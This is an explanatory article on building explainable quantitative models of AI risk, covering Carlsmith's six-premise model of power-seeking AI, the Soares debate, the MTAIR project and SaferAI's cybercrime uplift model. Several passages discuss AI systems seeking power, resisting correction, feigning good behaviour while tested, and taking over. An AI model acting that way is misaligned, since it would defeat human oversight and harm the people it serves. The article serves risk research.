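# Explainable quantitative models of AI risk: how they are built, what they need, and what makes them useful

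## What an explainable risk model is

An explainable quantitative model of AI risk calculates how likely or how large a harm from AI would be, in steps that a reader can follow from the assumptions to the result. The harms range from cybercrime committed with AI's help to loss of control, where AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. Engineers have used such models on a large scale since a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors, but models of AI risk are much newer. AI companies have mostly tested what their systems can do and set limits on those abilities. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) points out that an ability is only a potential source of harm. Before it does damage, somebody has to use it or the system has to act on its own, and defences have to fail. A risk model sets out those steps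 and puts numbers on them.

### Risk as a calculation

In everyday speech a risk is the chance of something bad. Safety engineers also count how bad it would be. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, start from a definition that the risk analysts Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick gave in 1981: a risk consists of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. Murray and colleagues turn this into a product of three terms:

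expected yearly harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

As an invented example, suppose criminals attempt a certain fraud 200 times a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $400,000. The expected harm is 200 × 0.05 × $400,000, or $4 million a year. "Expected" means the average over many such years; a single year might have four successful frauds or seventeen.

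A modeller estimates how much harm AI adds by doing the calculation twice. The first calculation assumes AI plays no part, or a negligible one, and gives the baseline, here 4 million. If AI tools raised the number of attempts to 300 and the success rate to 8%, the harm would be 9.6 million, and the difference of 5.6 million is the uplift. Some events, such as AI systems taking power from humans, could happen only once, so a model of one gives a probability by a stated date instead of a yearly frequency.

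The 5% in the example combines a chain of events, and modellers usually split it into a probability for each step, which they call decomposition. If 50% of attempts gain access to the victim's systems, 20% of those go unnoticed, and 50% of the unnoticed ones end in a payment, then the overall probability is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 5%. The last two figures are conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one event given that another has happened. Anyone estimating the 20% therefore has to treat it as a share of the attempts that gained access, not of all attempts. A specialist in detecting intruders can dispute that 20% without holding any view about fraud as a whole.

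Nobody knows the exact success rate, so the modeller replaces the single figure of 5% with a distribution, which describes how plausible each possible value is. The modeller might be 90% sure that there are between 100 and 400 attempts, that the success rate is between 1.25% and 20%, and that each success causes between $100,000 and $1.6 million of harm, with the earlier figures in the middle of these ranges. Monte Carlo simulation uses the three distributions to calculate a range for the result. A computer draws a random value for each input from its distribution, multiplies the three values, records the product, and repeats this many thousands of times.

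If the inputs vary independently and follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the middle result is still 4 million dollars. But a tenth of the results now fall outside the range from half a million to 32 million dollars, and the average is about 8.9 million because occasional draws in which all the inputs are high pull it up. Using the product of the three middle values as the expected harm would therefore underestimate it by more than half.

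Several kinds of diagram help lay out the steps. A fault tree begins with the harm and works backwards to its causes, joining them with AND where all must occur and with OR where any one is enough. If two independent causes each have a 10% chance, the harm has a 1% chance under AND and a 19% chance under OR. An event tree runs forwards from a first event. Touzet and colleagues sketch one that begins with a company releasing an AI model able to write convincing phishing messages (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). The tree then branches on whether anyone adapts the model for attacks, whether existing defences detect the attack, and whether it reaches critical infrastructure. The probability of an outcome is the product of the probabilities along its path.

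Trees become awkward when one underlying fact affects several steps. A Bayesian network can handle this. It represents variables as points joined by arrows, and each variable has a probability for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. Suppose an attack has two stages, and there is an even chance that the attackers have a capable AI system. If they have it, each stage succeeds 80% of the time; if not, 20%. On average, each stage succeeds half the time, so treating the stages as independent would give a 25% chance that both succeed. The correct figure is 34%, because attackers who pass the first stage mostly have the capable system. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that most current models assume independence, and that this is rarely justified because an AI system that is good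 at one part of an attack tends to be good at the others.

### What "explainable" means

A model is explainable if a reader can trace its result to named assumptions, change any one of them and see the new result, and find out which matter most. The fraud example meets all three conditions. Its 90% range extends a factor of eight above and below the middle. Learning the exact number of attempts would reduce that factor only to seven, while learning the exact success rate would reduce it to under five. A reader who can fund only one study would therefore learn more by studying the success rate. Modellers call this kind of check sensitivity analysis, and Jackson and colleagues note that it also shows where an error would do little damage.

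Explainability lets readers find a model's mistakes, but it doesn't make the model accurate. The fraud model is completely transparent, yet its numbers are invented. Touzet and colleagues favour quantification, but they warn against giving figures too much weight just because they look precise, and they say that quantitative estimates are not inherently more accurate than other kinds.

A model can be simple without being explainable. If nobody can say where the inputs to a three-input formula came from, a reader can trace the result back only one step. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of AI companies' safety policies, describes a company that had published its table for scoring risks. The assessors still could not tell how it arrived at its scores for factors such as duration, detectability and frequency, and they gave its risk modelling 14%. Publishing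 a model's code has the same limit, because a reader can see that the program multiplied by 0.05 but not why anyone believed that figure was right. The remedy, which is laborious, is to write down the evidence, assumptions and reasoning behind each estimate, as Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) ask assessors to do in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*.

The word "explainable" also has an older use in computing, for attempts to explain what goes on inside an AI system. That problem is largely unsolved. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and transformers and combine their failure rates, but Wisakanto and colleagues observe that a neural network cannot be divided this way. A risk model can still be explainable without explaining the AI system's inner workings. It may include the assumption that the system misbehaves in one case in a thousand, with the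 source of that figure. Because the inner workings are poorly understood, that input will have a wide range.

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), for example, presents a website that rates AI models in four categories of risk. Users can trace a rating back to the benchmark (a standard test) behind it. They can also switch between average and worst-case results and see how the ranking of the models changes, sometimes substantially. However, the ratings are grades, not probabilities or amounts of harm.

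Three harder cases clarify what counts as an explainable risk model. In the first, someone announces a 10% chance of catastrophe from AI and says nothing more. This meets none of the definition's requirements, because listeners don't know what counts as a catastrophe or by when it would happen, and if they disagree they can only offer a different number.

Now suppose a forecaster gives the same 10% with two pages of reasons, including that governments will probably react to early warnings. This is much better, because a reader can see the reasons and dispute them. But a reader who thinks governments are only 50% likely to react can't tell from the two pages whether the 10% should become 12% or 30%. The forecaster could turn the rationale into a small model by splitting the number into an 80% chance that governments react, a 4% risk if they do, and a 34% risk if they don't, which together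 give 10%. The reader can then replace the 80% with 50% and get a risk of 19%.

The last case is a spreadsheet with 150 variables that nobody can follow. It has all the rules the forecaster lacked, and anyone can alter a cell and watch the total move. Formally it passes. Yet no reader can say which assumptions produced the answer, so it fails the test that the definition exists to apply. Size alone is not what sinks it. If its makers grouped the cells into a dozen parts with written definitions, and found that five inputs accounted for nearly all the movement in the result, most readers could work with a page about those five. (They would have to vary inputs together as well as singly, since some matter only in combination.)

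### Why people asked for such models

The best-known demand for an explainable risk model came from Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University. His April 2023 blog post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, responded to a paper by Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, who had argued that it does and put the probability of doom above 80%. Cowen asked for the model behind the figure. He wanted it to account for people keeping and recommending the AIs that please them, at least for a while, and for people's ability to give AIs incentives through something like a contract. He also asked how well validated a model had to be before its author announced such a number in public, and closed by asking, "may I talk you down to 79% chance of doom?" With only the headline figure, nobody could say what would make it 79% rather than 80%.

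Cowen repeated the complaint the next month on Russ Roberts's podcast EconTalk, in an episode he announced in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023). The forum post *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* quotes the key passages. Cowen said that COVID and climate change have models that anyone can inspect and that people then test against data, but that "there isn't a single model done" for AI and human extinction after some twenty years of serious discussion.

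This was not literally true. Touzet and colleagues cite a 2017 paper in which Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum used fault trees, without numbers, to map how a superintelligent AI could cause a catastrophe. In 2022, Joseph Carlsmith published a chain of conditional probabilities for AI taking power. But neither had been tested against data, which was half of what Cowen asked for. One person who replied to the forum post had built a small simulation and sent it to Cowen, and reported that he called it "cool, but not actual evidence." Another commenter thought the request was misguided because so much was unknown about where the technology would lead that mathematics would only give a false impression of knowledge, which would be worse than nothing.

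A more interesting reply was to accept the request but question what it could mean for political and social steps. No one has a mathematical model of whether the United States and China will fight a war over Taiwan, and analysts instead run war games and consult specialists. Physicists have exact models of nuclear fission, but no one has an exact model of whether a particular government will decide to build a bomb. Even the COVID models that Cowen held up as examples computed the spread of infection but relied on judgement about how the public would behave. On this view, a fair model of AI catastrophe would use technical models for the technical questions and expert judgement for the rest.

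Others doubted that this would satisfy him, because economists expect a model to describe what the companies, governments and AI systems each want and how they respond to one another, which a survey of experts doesn't do. That is a good objection to any model that fills in a step with an average of opinions and leaves out the causes, but not to explainability. A number based on judgement can be a good assumption as long as readers know that it is a judgement, whose it is, and how the result changes if they replace it with their own.

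The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has since called on developers of the most advanced models to carry out risk modelling by "state of the art" methods, though Jackson and colleagues point out that it does not define them. Murray and colleagues add that numbers make any prediction easier to test. A forecast that AI will increase cybercrime "significantly" is hard to refute, but flat yearly losses would be evidence against a forecast of ten times the damage.

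### Three demands that conflict

A good model would be complete and traceable, and would use only inputs that someone can estimate. No model of AI risk meets all three criteria, and improving a model on one usually makes it worse on another.

Completeness takes the most work. If a model's scenarios cover only part of what could go wrong, the total comes out too low, and participants in the workshop suspected that many present methods yield lower bounds for this reason. Adding scenarios helps, as does letting defenders adapt and attackers change tactics, but every addition brings more inputs, and the inputs may depend on one another. Jackson and colleagues count 10 pairs for five inputs and 45 for ten. By the same arithmetic, the spreadsheet with 150 variables has 11,175 pairs, more than any panel of experts will estimate or any reader will check.

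A smaller model does not always have inputs that are easier to estimate, either. The smallest possible model has one input, the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. Everybody can trace the result, but nobody has a sound way to estimate the input. A model between that size and the spreadsheet can have inputs narrow enough for a specialist to estimate and few enough for a reader to keep in mind.

Modellers have tried various compromises. Murray and colleagues sort attacks by who carries them out, against whom and by what means, then model a representative selection. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to cybercrime. Wisakanto and colleagues cover a wide range of hazards but ask for less precision about each, so an assessor chooses a band, such as an order of magnitude, instead of a single number.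 The workshop leaned towards building several models for different questions rather than one general model. How much incompleteness matters then depends on the question. A model that omits half the ways an attack could happen may still show which of two safeguards prevents more of the other half, but it gives no grounds for believing that the total risk is small.

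## A model of AI taking power, step by step

The best-known model of AI taking power from humans has only six inputs. Joseph Carlsmith released it in April 2021, when he was a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, and reissued it the following year with a higher overall estimate of the risk. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) starts from the idea that power helps with almost any goal. An AI system whose goals differ from the ones its makers intended would therefore have a reason to gain money, computers and influence, and to stop people from correcting it. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't actively resist the clean-up.

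The model covers only AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out. And they understand, with reasonable accuracy, what they would gain by having power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware".

### The six premises

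Each premise is about what will happen by 2070, and each probability after the first assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Assumes | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | – | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 1 | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 1–2 | 40% | 21% |
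| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 1–3 | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 1–4 | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 1–5 | 95% | 5.1% |

The 40% for premise 5 is the chance of an AI takeover if AI systems have already done about six times the damage of Hurricane Katrina by seeking power. Carlsmith's numbers imply a 14% chance of reaching that point, so the model's overall chance of a takeover is well below 40%.

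The 65% for the first premise is Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, and he invites readers to substitute theirs. He gives the second premise 80% because planning and strategic awareness seem useful for much of the work people want AI to do. Most of the other 20% is for the possibility that collections of narrow tools do that work instead. The premise is narrower than the claim that somebody will try to build AI agents, though critics have since mocked the 80% by reading it that way. One commenter who thought Carlsmith's overall probability was much too low still gave this premise only 90 to 95%, because some other design might be more competitive by the time APS systems are feasible.

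Premise 3 is a comparison, and Carlsmith found it the hardest to think about. He expects it to be very difficult to give a system exactly the right goals, because current training methods select for good behaviour without directly controlling the goals behind it. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it will meet, and testing should expose many failures before deployment. He thinks a system could pretend to be better behaved than it is, though this would require a particular pattern of incentives and the deception would have to go unnoticed.

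Once premises 2 and 3 hold, he thinks premise 4 becomes much more likely, because somebody careless will be tempted to deploy a dangerous system. But smaller accidents might alert people first, and everyone has strong reasons to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake. On premise 5, he thinks the world might still respond effectively after such damage. Premise 6 is there because he defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. Permanent loss of power would almost certainly do that, even if nobody died.

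Carlsmith rounds the product to 5% and would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes in which one of the premises is false, such as one where somebody builds an APS system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10%, but he did not say which premises had changed. Raising the first two premises alone would not have been enough, because even if both were certain, the other four would multiply to 9.9%. A total above 10% therefore needs either higher numbers for the later premises or more weight on scenarios outside the chain. Doubling premise 5 to 80% would be enough by itself, and he had told one reviewer that he was thinking of raising it.

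Carlsmith has not replaced the 2021 premise figures, though when he moved to the AI company Anthropic in November 2025, he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he was substantially more worried about misalignment, meaning AI systems with the wrong goals, than is typical there. He has also criticised his report for neglecting the trade-offs that a system of limited power would face before trying to gain more. Such a system might have the wrong goals and still decide that the attempt was too risky, and none of the six premises covers that decision separately.

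### A map of the debate and an interactive model

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project began by mapping the disagreements about AI risk instead of estimating numbers. In 2021 its members, some of them from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, began publishing a map of the hypotheses in the debate, which built on a 2019 diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) summarises the work.

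The map begins with questions such as how fast computer hardware will improve and how much we can learn about AI from human evolution. The answers affect the estimates for later questions, including how quickly AI would improve after reaching human level and whether safety research would help. The map ends with two kinds of failure. Either one AI system or a coalition gains a decisive advantage over everybody else, or people lose control gradually without anyone seizing it. An arrow between two questions means that learning the answer to one should change the estimate for the other, whether or not one causes the other. For example, learning whether advanced AI will act as an agent should change the estimate of whether it would try to redesign itself. That should change the estimate of how suddenly its abilities might grow, which in turn should change the estimated chance of catastrophe.

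The team left most of the numbers for later. In 2023, Sammy Martin, Lonnie Chrisman and Aryeh Englander published an interactive model for the project, built around Carlsmith's six premises rather than the map. The model has about 150 components, and its opening page has a slider for each premise. Moving a slider updates the probability that each premise and all the earlier ones are true. Users can also load other people's estimates, fit distributions to the spread among them, and give weight to outside views.

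The map shows how one doubt affects several questions, but it doesn't produce a total. The interactive model does, but its premises aren't linked, so a user who decides that governments will ignore warnings has to remember to move the sliders for both premise 4 and premise 5.

### What the reviewers made of it

Open Philanthropy asked other researchers to review the argument and give their own probabilities. Carlsmith published the results in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) and added a few more reviews over the next two years. The twelve overall probabilities range from 0.00002%, or one in five million, to more than 77%. The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest, mainly because he put premise 3 at 0.1% and premise 5 at 0.5%. Daniel Kokotajlo gave 65%, although his answers to the six premises multiply to 44%. He was one of several reviewers who thought multiplying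 the probabilities of a long list of steps makes the result too low.

Martin, Chrisman and Englander report a median of 9.15% among the reviewers, but the median of the reviewers' own totals is just under 3%. The 9.15% probably comes from multiplying the median answers to each premise, which gives about 9%. Most of the low totals come from one or two very low answers, on different premises for different reviewers. David Wallace, for example, put premise 1 at 10%, and an anonymous reviewer put premise 4 at 10%. These answers have little effect on the median for each premise, so multiplying the medians gives a higher figure. Anyone quoting a typical estimate from the reviews should say which method it uses.

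The interactive model gives no total for a few reviewers who were reluctant to accept how Carlsmith divided the problem. Wallace left the last premise blank, and another anonymous reviewer left out premise 3. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, preferred a shorter version with three steps, and his review gives the fullest argument against using six.

### Do more steps mean a lower answer?

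The three-step version in Carlsmith's appendix has these steps: APS systems become feasible (65%), safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones (35%), and the dangerous ones take power from humanity on a catastrophic scale (20%). In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares gives these steps probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%.

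Soares's figure for the first step is 1.3 times Carlsmith's, for the second 2.7 times, and for the third almost five times. So the two men disagree somewhat about when such AI will arrive and far more about what happens once somebody deploys it, which a reader couldn't tell from their totals of 77% and 5%. Soares thinks that an AI system able to do a trillion dollars of damage would be only slightly less capable than one able to kill everyone, so there would rarely be a useful warning. He also thinks people would waste any warning, as he believes they did with COVID. Carlsmith expects a big enough AI disaster to cause a fierce backlash, citing the reaction to the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island.

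Soares objected that the method commits the multiple-stage fallacy, a term from his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky. Someone breaks an event into many steps, gives each a modest probability to sound reasonable, and multiplies the probabilities. If every step gets 50%, three steps give 12.5% and six give 1.6%, whatever the event. Carlsmith's 5% falls between those two figures, and Soares suspected that it mostly reflected this habit.

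Soares tested this on himself by answering all six premises off the cuff, and got 69% instead of 77%. Doubling the number of steps therefore lowered his estimate by eight points, which supports his complaint. But Carlsmith got 5% from the same six premises, so most of the gap between them comes from what they believe about AI. Carlsmith's own estimates are slightly inconsistent. He got 5.1% with six steps and 4.6% with three, although removing requirements should never lower a probability. The discrepancy is tiny compared with his range of 1% to 40%.

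More fundamentally, Soares argues that later probabilities should rise as earlier steps come true, because whatever caused those steps is probably still present. The two-stage attack described earlier had such a shared cause, and the error from ignoring one grows with the number of steps. Suppose four things have to go wrong, each with an 80% chance if the institutions in charge are incompetent and 20% if not, and there is a 50% chance that they are incompetent. Multiplying the four separate chances of 50% gives 6%, but the correct probability that all four happen is 21%. The correct probabilities for the four steps, each assuming the ones before, are 50%, 68%, 76% and 79%. People who find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened will tend to estimate the later probabilities too close to 50%.

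Carlsmith had warned of this bias in his report, and in his reply to Soares he proposed dividing the problem better. If one factor drives several steps, it should be its own premise. In the example, the first premise would be that the institutions are incompetent (50%) and the second that all four things then go wrong (41%), which gives 20.5%, almost the full probability. He also argued that some events really do require many things to happen. The chance of winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning while a shark eats you should be tiny, and leaving out the steps would only hide why. He thought even the shortest argument about AI needed about three premises: that the technology arrives, that controlling it is a real problem, and that people fail to solve it. He saw no strong reason to expect the timing of AI's arrival to depend on how hard it is to control.

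### Listing what survival needs

Shortening the list does not answer Soares's other objection, which is that Carlsmith listed the things that must happen for a catastrophe when he could equally have listed the things that must happen for humanity to survive. A person who gives every step a 50% chance gets a 1.6% chance of catastrophe from six steps on the first list and a 98.4% chance from six steps on the second.

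Turning each premise into its opposite doesn't test for this. Carlsmith did that in his appendix, for example replacing the 65% chance that APS systems become feasible with a 35% chance that they don't. He got a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the same answer as before, because any one of the opposites is enough for humanity to escape. Soares wanted a list of conditions that must all hold for humanity to survive. As an illustration rather than his own estimate, he suggested that humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%), and researchers who take the danger seriously and deal with it competently (60%). The chance of getting all three is 22.5%, so the risk of catastrophe would be at least 77.5%.

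Carlsmith replied that the argument depends on whether people really need all three. They might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or with mediocre researchers if the problem turned out to be easy. Suppose they are sure to survive if they get all three, and have a 30% chance if they don't. Then their chance of survival is 46%, twice the chance of getting all three.

The two calculations are compatible. Carlsmith's premises are together enough for a catastrophe, so the product of their probabilities is a minimum for the risk. Soares's illustration also gives a minimum, but only if survival requires all three conditions. Carlsmith and Soares disagree about how far the real risk lies above Carlsmith's minimum. Martin, Chrisman and Englander saw merit in both approaches. Humanity has survived earlier dangers without meeting any list of conditions, which counts against Soares's list.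 But if many groups are building AI and any one of them could cause a catastrophe, many things do have to go right. They concluded that modellers should be uncertain about the framing as well as the numbers, and suggested building a model of each kind and comparing them, though their own model uses only Carlsmith's framing.

### Trouble with the steps themselves

Martin later took the interactive model to a workshop with a group of research fellows, and most of the problems they found were in the wording of the premises, which better numbers would not fix.

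The fellows thought "advanced capability" was too vague and wanted to replace it with measurable skills, such as hacking or spreading propaganda. The order in which the abilities arrive also matters. A system that understands power before it can plan well might try to manipulate people clumsily and get caught, which would give a useful warning. The vagueness also makes premise 1 harder to estimate, because most published forecasts are about when AI will match humans across a wide range of tasks or when it will transform the economy, and neither is the same as an APS system. Researchers disagree about which of the three will come first, so a modeller who borrows a date from one of those forecasts has to guess how to adjust it.

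One response to vague premises is to divide them differently. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises to a related set of claims in a table. One is that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are still in training or already in use. Researchers can test for this knowledge today, and it directly affects whether a system could behave well only while people are testing it.

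The fellows also found that the later steps combine very different scenarios. Under premise 3, safe systems are much harder to build, but some may still be built. So anyone estimating the probability of premise 4 has to average over a world where safe APS systems help to defend against dangerous ones, a world where early accidents have led to strict controls, and a world where a dangerous system appears too suddenly for anyone to react.

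Carlsmith's 65% could be an average of very different cases. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that safe systems are available for defence in half the cases, and that trillion-dollar damage has a 40% chance in those cases and a 90% chance in the others. The average is then 65%. A reader who thinks defenders will be available in 80% of cases should use 50% instead, but could not work that out from the premise. The mix of cases also changes from one step to the next. If the damage happens, the chance that no defenders were available rises from 50% to 69%, and the estimate for premise 5 should take that into account. The fellows suggested dividing premise 3 into the chance that somebody builds a dangerous system and the difficulty of building a safe one, which would separate some of these cases.

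The trillion dollars of damage fits a scenario in which AI systems do visible harm on the way to taking over, but not one in which people hand over more and more authority to a system that seems to behave well and acquires its resources legally. In that case, there may be no damage to count until it is too late. It was also unclear whether money spent on defence should count towards the trillion.

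Finally, rapid technological or social change could end in catastrophe without any AI seeking power. The fellows worried that the model encourages people to equate avoiding a takeover with being safe. Carlsmith says he left out other kinds of catastrophe, including those in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people, so his 5% is an estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI, not the total risk from AI.

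### Extracting models from written arguments

Carlsmith took months to build his model by hand, and most written arguments about AI risk don't present numbers as conveniently as his does. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of a 2025 thesis, proposes automating this work with an approach called AMTAIR. A language model reads a text and identifies the main claims, which claims support which, the unstated assumptions, and the places where the author expresses doubt. Software then turns these into a Bayesian network. If this worked well, a reader could convert rival arguments into the same format and see where they differ.

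Most of the probabilities a full model needs are missing even from Carlsmith's report, which is about as easy a case as there is. If each of the six premises may depend on all the earlier ones, the first needs one probability, the second needs two (one if the first is true and one if it is false), the third needs four, and so on up to 32 for the sixth, for a total of 63. Carlsmith supplied six, all for the case in which every earlier premise is true. Those were enough to calculate his 5%, but anyone who wants to know the chance of catastrophe if, say, the incentives turn out to be weak needs some of the other 57. Software that builds a network from the report has to leave the missing numbers blank, set them to zero or guess, and the network should label any guesses.

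The chapter's summary of Carlsmith's argument also shows why someone has to check the steps as well as the total. It attributes six premises to him, with probabilities of 80%, 95%, 40%, 65%, 50% and 65%. Five of these figures appear in his report, but in a different order and attached to different claims. For example, Carlsmith gives 95% as the chance that permanent loss of power would be a catastrophe, but the chapter gives it as the chance that AI systems will pursue objectives in the world. The chapter repeats Carlsmith's total of 5%, although the figures it lists multiply to 6.4%.

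## A model that turns test scores into damage

Carlsmith had to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, whereas a modeller of cybercrime can start from losses published by police forces and security companies and ask how much AI would add to them. In December 2025 the non-profit SaferAI published two papers that take this approach. Murray and colleagues set out a six-step method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies it to nine kinds of attack. The team measures economic damage in dollars per year and links it to an AI system's scores on tests of hacking skill. Anyone who knows a new system's scores could then look up an estimate of the damage it would do if criminals used it.

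### Nine scenarios out of 560

The first step is to choose what to model. Five levels of attacker, 16 sectors of critical infrastructure and seven types of attack make 560 combinations, too many to model in detail. The team removed near-duplicates and unrealistic combinations, such as hobbyists breaking into power grids. They favoured attacks that had been common in the past, and kept only those in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. After several rounds with four cybersecurity specialists, nine combinations were left.

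| Attackers | Target | Attack | Expected damage with late-2025 AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lone amateur | Small firms, regional banks | Phishing and invoice fraud | Higher (largest rise) |
| One to three people | Small organisations with sensitive data | Data theft and extortion | Higher |
| One to three people | Small firms | Stealing passwords to sell | Higher |
| A gang of about ten | Banks, retailers, telecoms firms | Denial of service | Higher |
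| A gang of about ten | Small firms | Ransomware | Higher |
| A gang of about ten | Large firms | Ransomware | Lower |
| A leading hacking institution | A regional electricity company | Sabotage | Higher |
| A leading hacking institution | A major electricity company | Sabotage | Higher |
| A leading state's top cyber unit | A weapons manufacturer | Espionage | Lower |

Murray and colleagues left out attacks in which they expected AI to add little, so the seven rises out of nine in the last column are almost no guide to what share of all cybercrime AI makes worse. They also favoured attacks with a history, which tends to exclude new ones, such as AI agents that choose and attack their own targets. They accept this bias in a forecast of the next 12 months because they think novel attacks will probably be a fairly small part of the total over so short a period. The bias would be much harder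 to defend in a five-year forecast.

### Attackers, attempts, stages and damage

In the second step, the team divides each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, how many attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful one. Keeping the first two separate, rather than combining them into a total number of attempts, shows whether AI brings in new attackers or lets existing ones work faster.

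The team models the chance of success in the most detail. They divide it into stages taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 objectives that attackers pursue, such as initial access, privilege escalation and lateral movement. They include a stage only if failing at it would end the attack, and leave it out if another stage already accounts for the same way of failing. Each stage either succeeds or fails, and experts estimate its chance of success assuming the previous stage succeeded.

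Some stages can be completed with any of several techniques, so the chance of success depends on whether an attacker can try more than one. Suppose two techniques each work 40% of the time. If the attacker can try both and their outcomes are independent, the stage succeeds 64% of the time. If trying one rules out the other, perhaps because a failed attempt alerts the victim, the chance stays at 40%.

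The third step is to fill in the baseline. In an invented example, 100 criminal groups each make 10 attempts a year. The attack has four stages, with success probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, and each successful attack does $200,000 of damage. The chance of getting through all four stages is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 3%, so the 1,000 attempts produce 30 successes and $6 million of damage a year.

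SaferAI took its baseline figures from case studies and statistics that mostly predate criminals' widespread use of AI. The baseline allows for attackers whose AI is too weak to solve even the easiest test task in the model. A specialist then reviewed each scenario. To test whether such reviews would catch mistakes, the team gave one reviewer a model with 12 probabilities. They had falsified three of the probabilities and the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the trial had only one reviewer, and he could only catch errors that conflicted with something he knew.

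### From a test task to a probability

A score on a hacking test doesn't show how many criminals will attack or how often they will succeed, so somebody has to translate it into those numbers. The fourth step is to choose the tests, which serve as risk indicators. The team looked at more than 20 benchmarks and chose two. Cybench consists of 40 exercises from hacking competitions, and BountyBench of 40 real vulnerabilities for which companies had offered rewards. Both had tasks that the best AI systems of 2025 could not do, and the team could rank the tasks by difficulty. Each factor in a scenario depends on one of the two tests, even where neither fits it well. For instance, the team had no suitable test of deceiving people, although several of the attacks depend on it.

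In the fifth step, experts consider a series of about five tasks, from easy to hard. For each task, they imagine an AI system that can reliably do it and everything easier, but usually fails at anything harder. Then they estimate what each factor in the scenario would be if the attackers had that system. A scenario with ten factors needs 50 estimates. Each includes a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies between them. To save effort, the team doesn't ask about any stage that already succeeds at least 85% of the time, since AI could multiply its success rate by no more than 1.18.

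Nine cybersecurity specialists did this for ransomware against small firms. For the other eight scenarios, the team had a language model play the part of five different specialists. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) has since proposed a more rigorous evaluation of this technique.

In the invented example, suppose the experts think that an AI system able to do a certain task would raise the number of groups from 100 to 150 and the four probabilities to 0.6, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4. The chance of success becomes 7.2%. Now 1,500 attempts produce 108 successes and $21.6 million of damage, which is 3.6 times the baseline, an uplift of $15.6 million. Repeating the calculation for harder tasks produces a table that converts test results into damage.

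These estimates assume that every attacker has the AI system and that nothing limits its use. SaferAI left out AI companies' safeguards because determined attackers could generally get round them, but a modeller could easily add them to the model. If safeguards kept the AI out of half the attacks in the example, the uplift would be $7.8 million instead of $15.6 million.

The last step combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. In each run the computer picks one expert at random and uses only that expert's answers, because an expert who is pessimistic about one factor may well be pessimistic about the rest. Suppose one expert expects 100 groups and a 3% success rate, while another expects 200 groups and 6%. With the other numbers as before, their totals are $6 million and $24 million, an average of $15 million. If the computer also paired each expert's number of groups with the other's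 success rate, half the results would be $12 million. The average would drop to $13.5 million, and the extremes would look less likely than the experts think.

### Where the increase comes from

In the example, damage rose from $6 million to $21.6 million because there were more attackers and a larger share of their attempts succeeded. The extra attackers alone would have added $3 million, and the higher success rate alone would have added $8.4 million. The other $4.2 million of the rise arose only because both happened together, so simple subtraction can't divide the rise between the two causes.

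Logarithms solve this problem because they turn multiplication into addition. The number of attackers rose by a factor of 1.5 and the success rate by a factor of 2.4, for a combined factor of 3.6. In base-10 logarithms, this becomes 0.176 + 0.380 = 0.556. So about 32% of the rise comes from the number of attackers and 68% from the success rate.

The same method can measure how much each stage contributes to the increase. All four probabilities rose by ten percentage points, but the fourth stage accounts for 22% of the increase and the first for only 14%, because the fourth stage's rise from 0.3 to 0.4 is proportionally larger than the first stage's rise from 0.5 to 0.6. When the probability of success rises equally at every stage, the stage where attackers used to fail most often therefore contributes the most.

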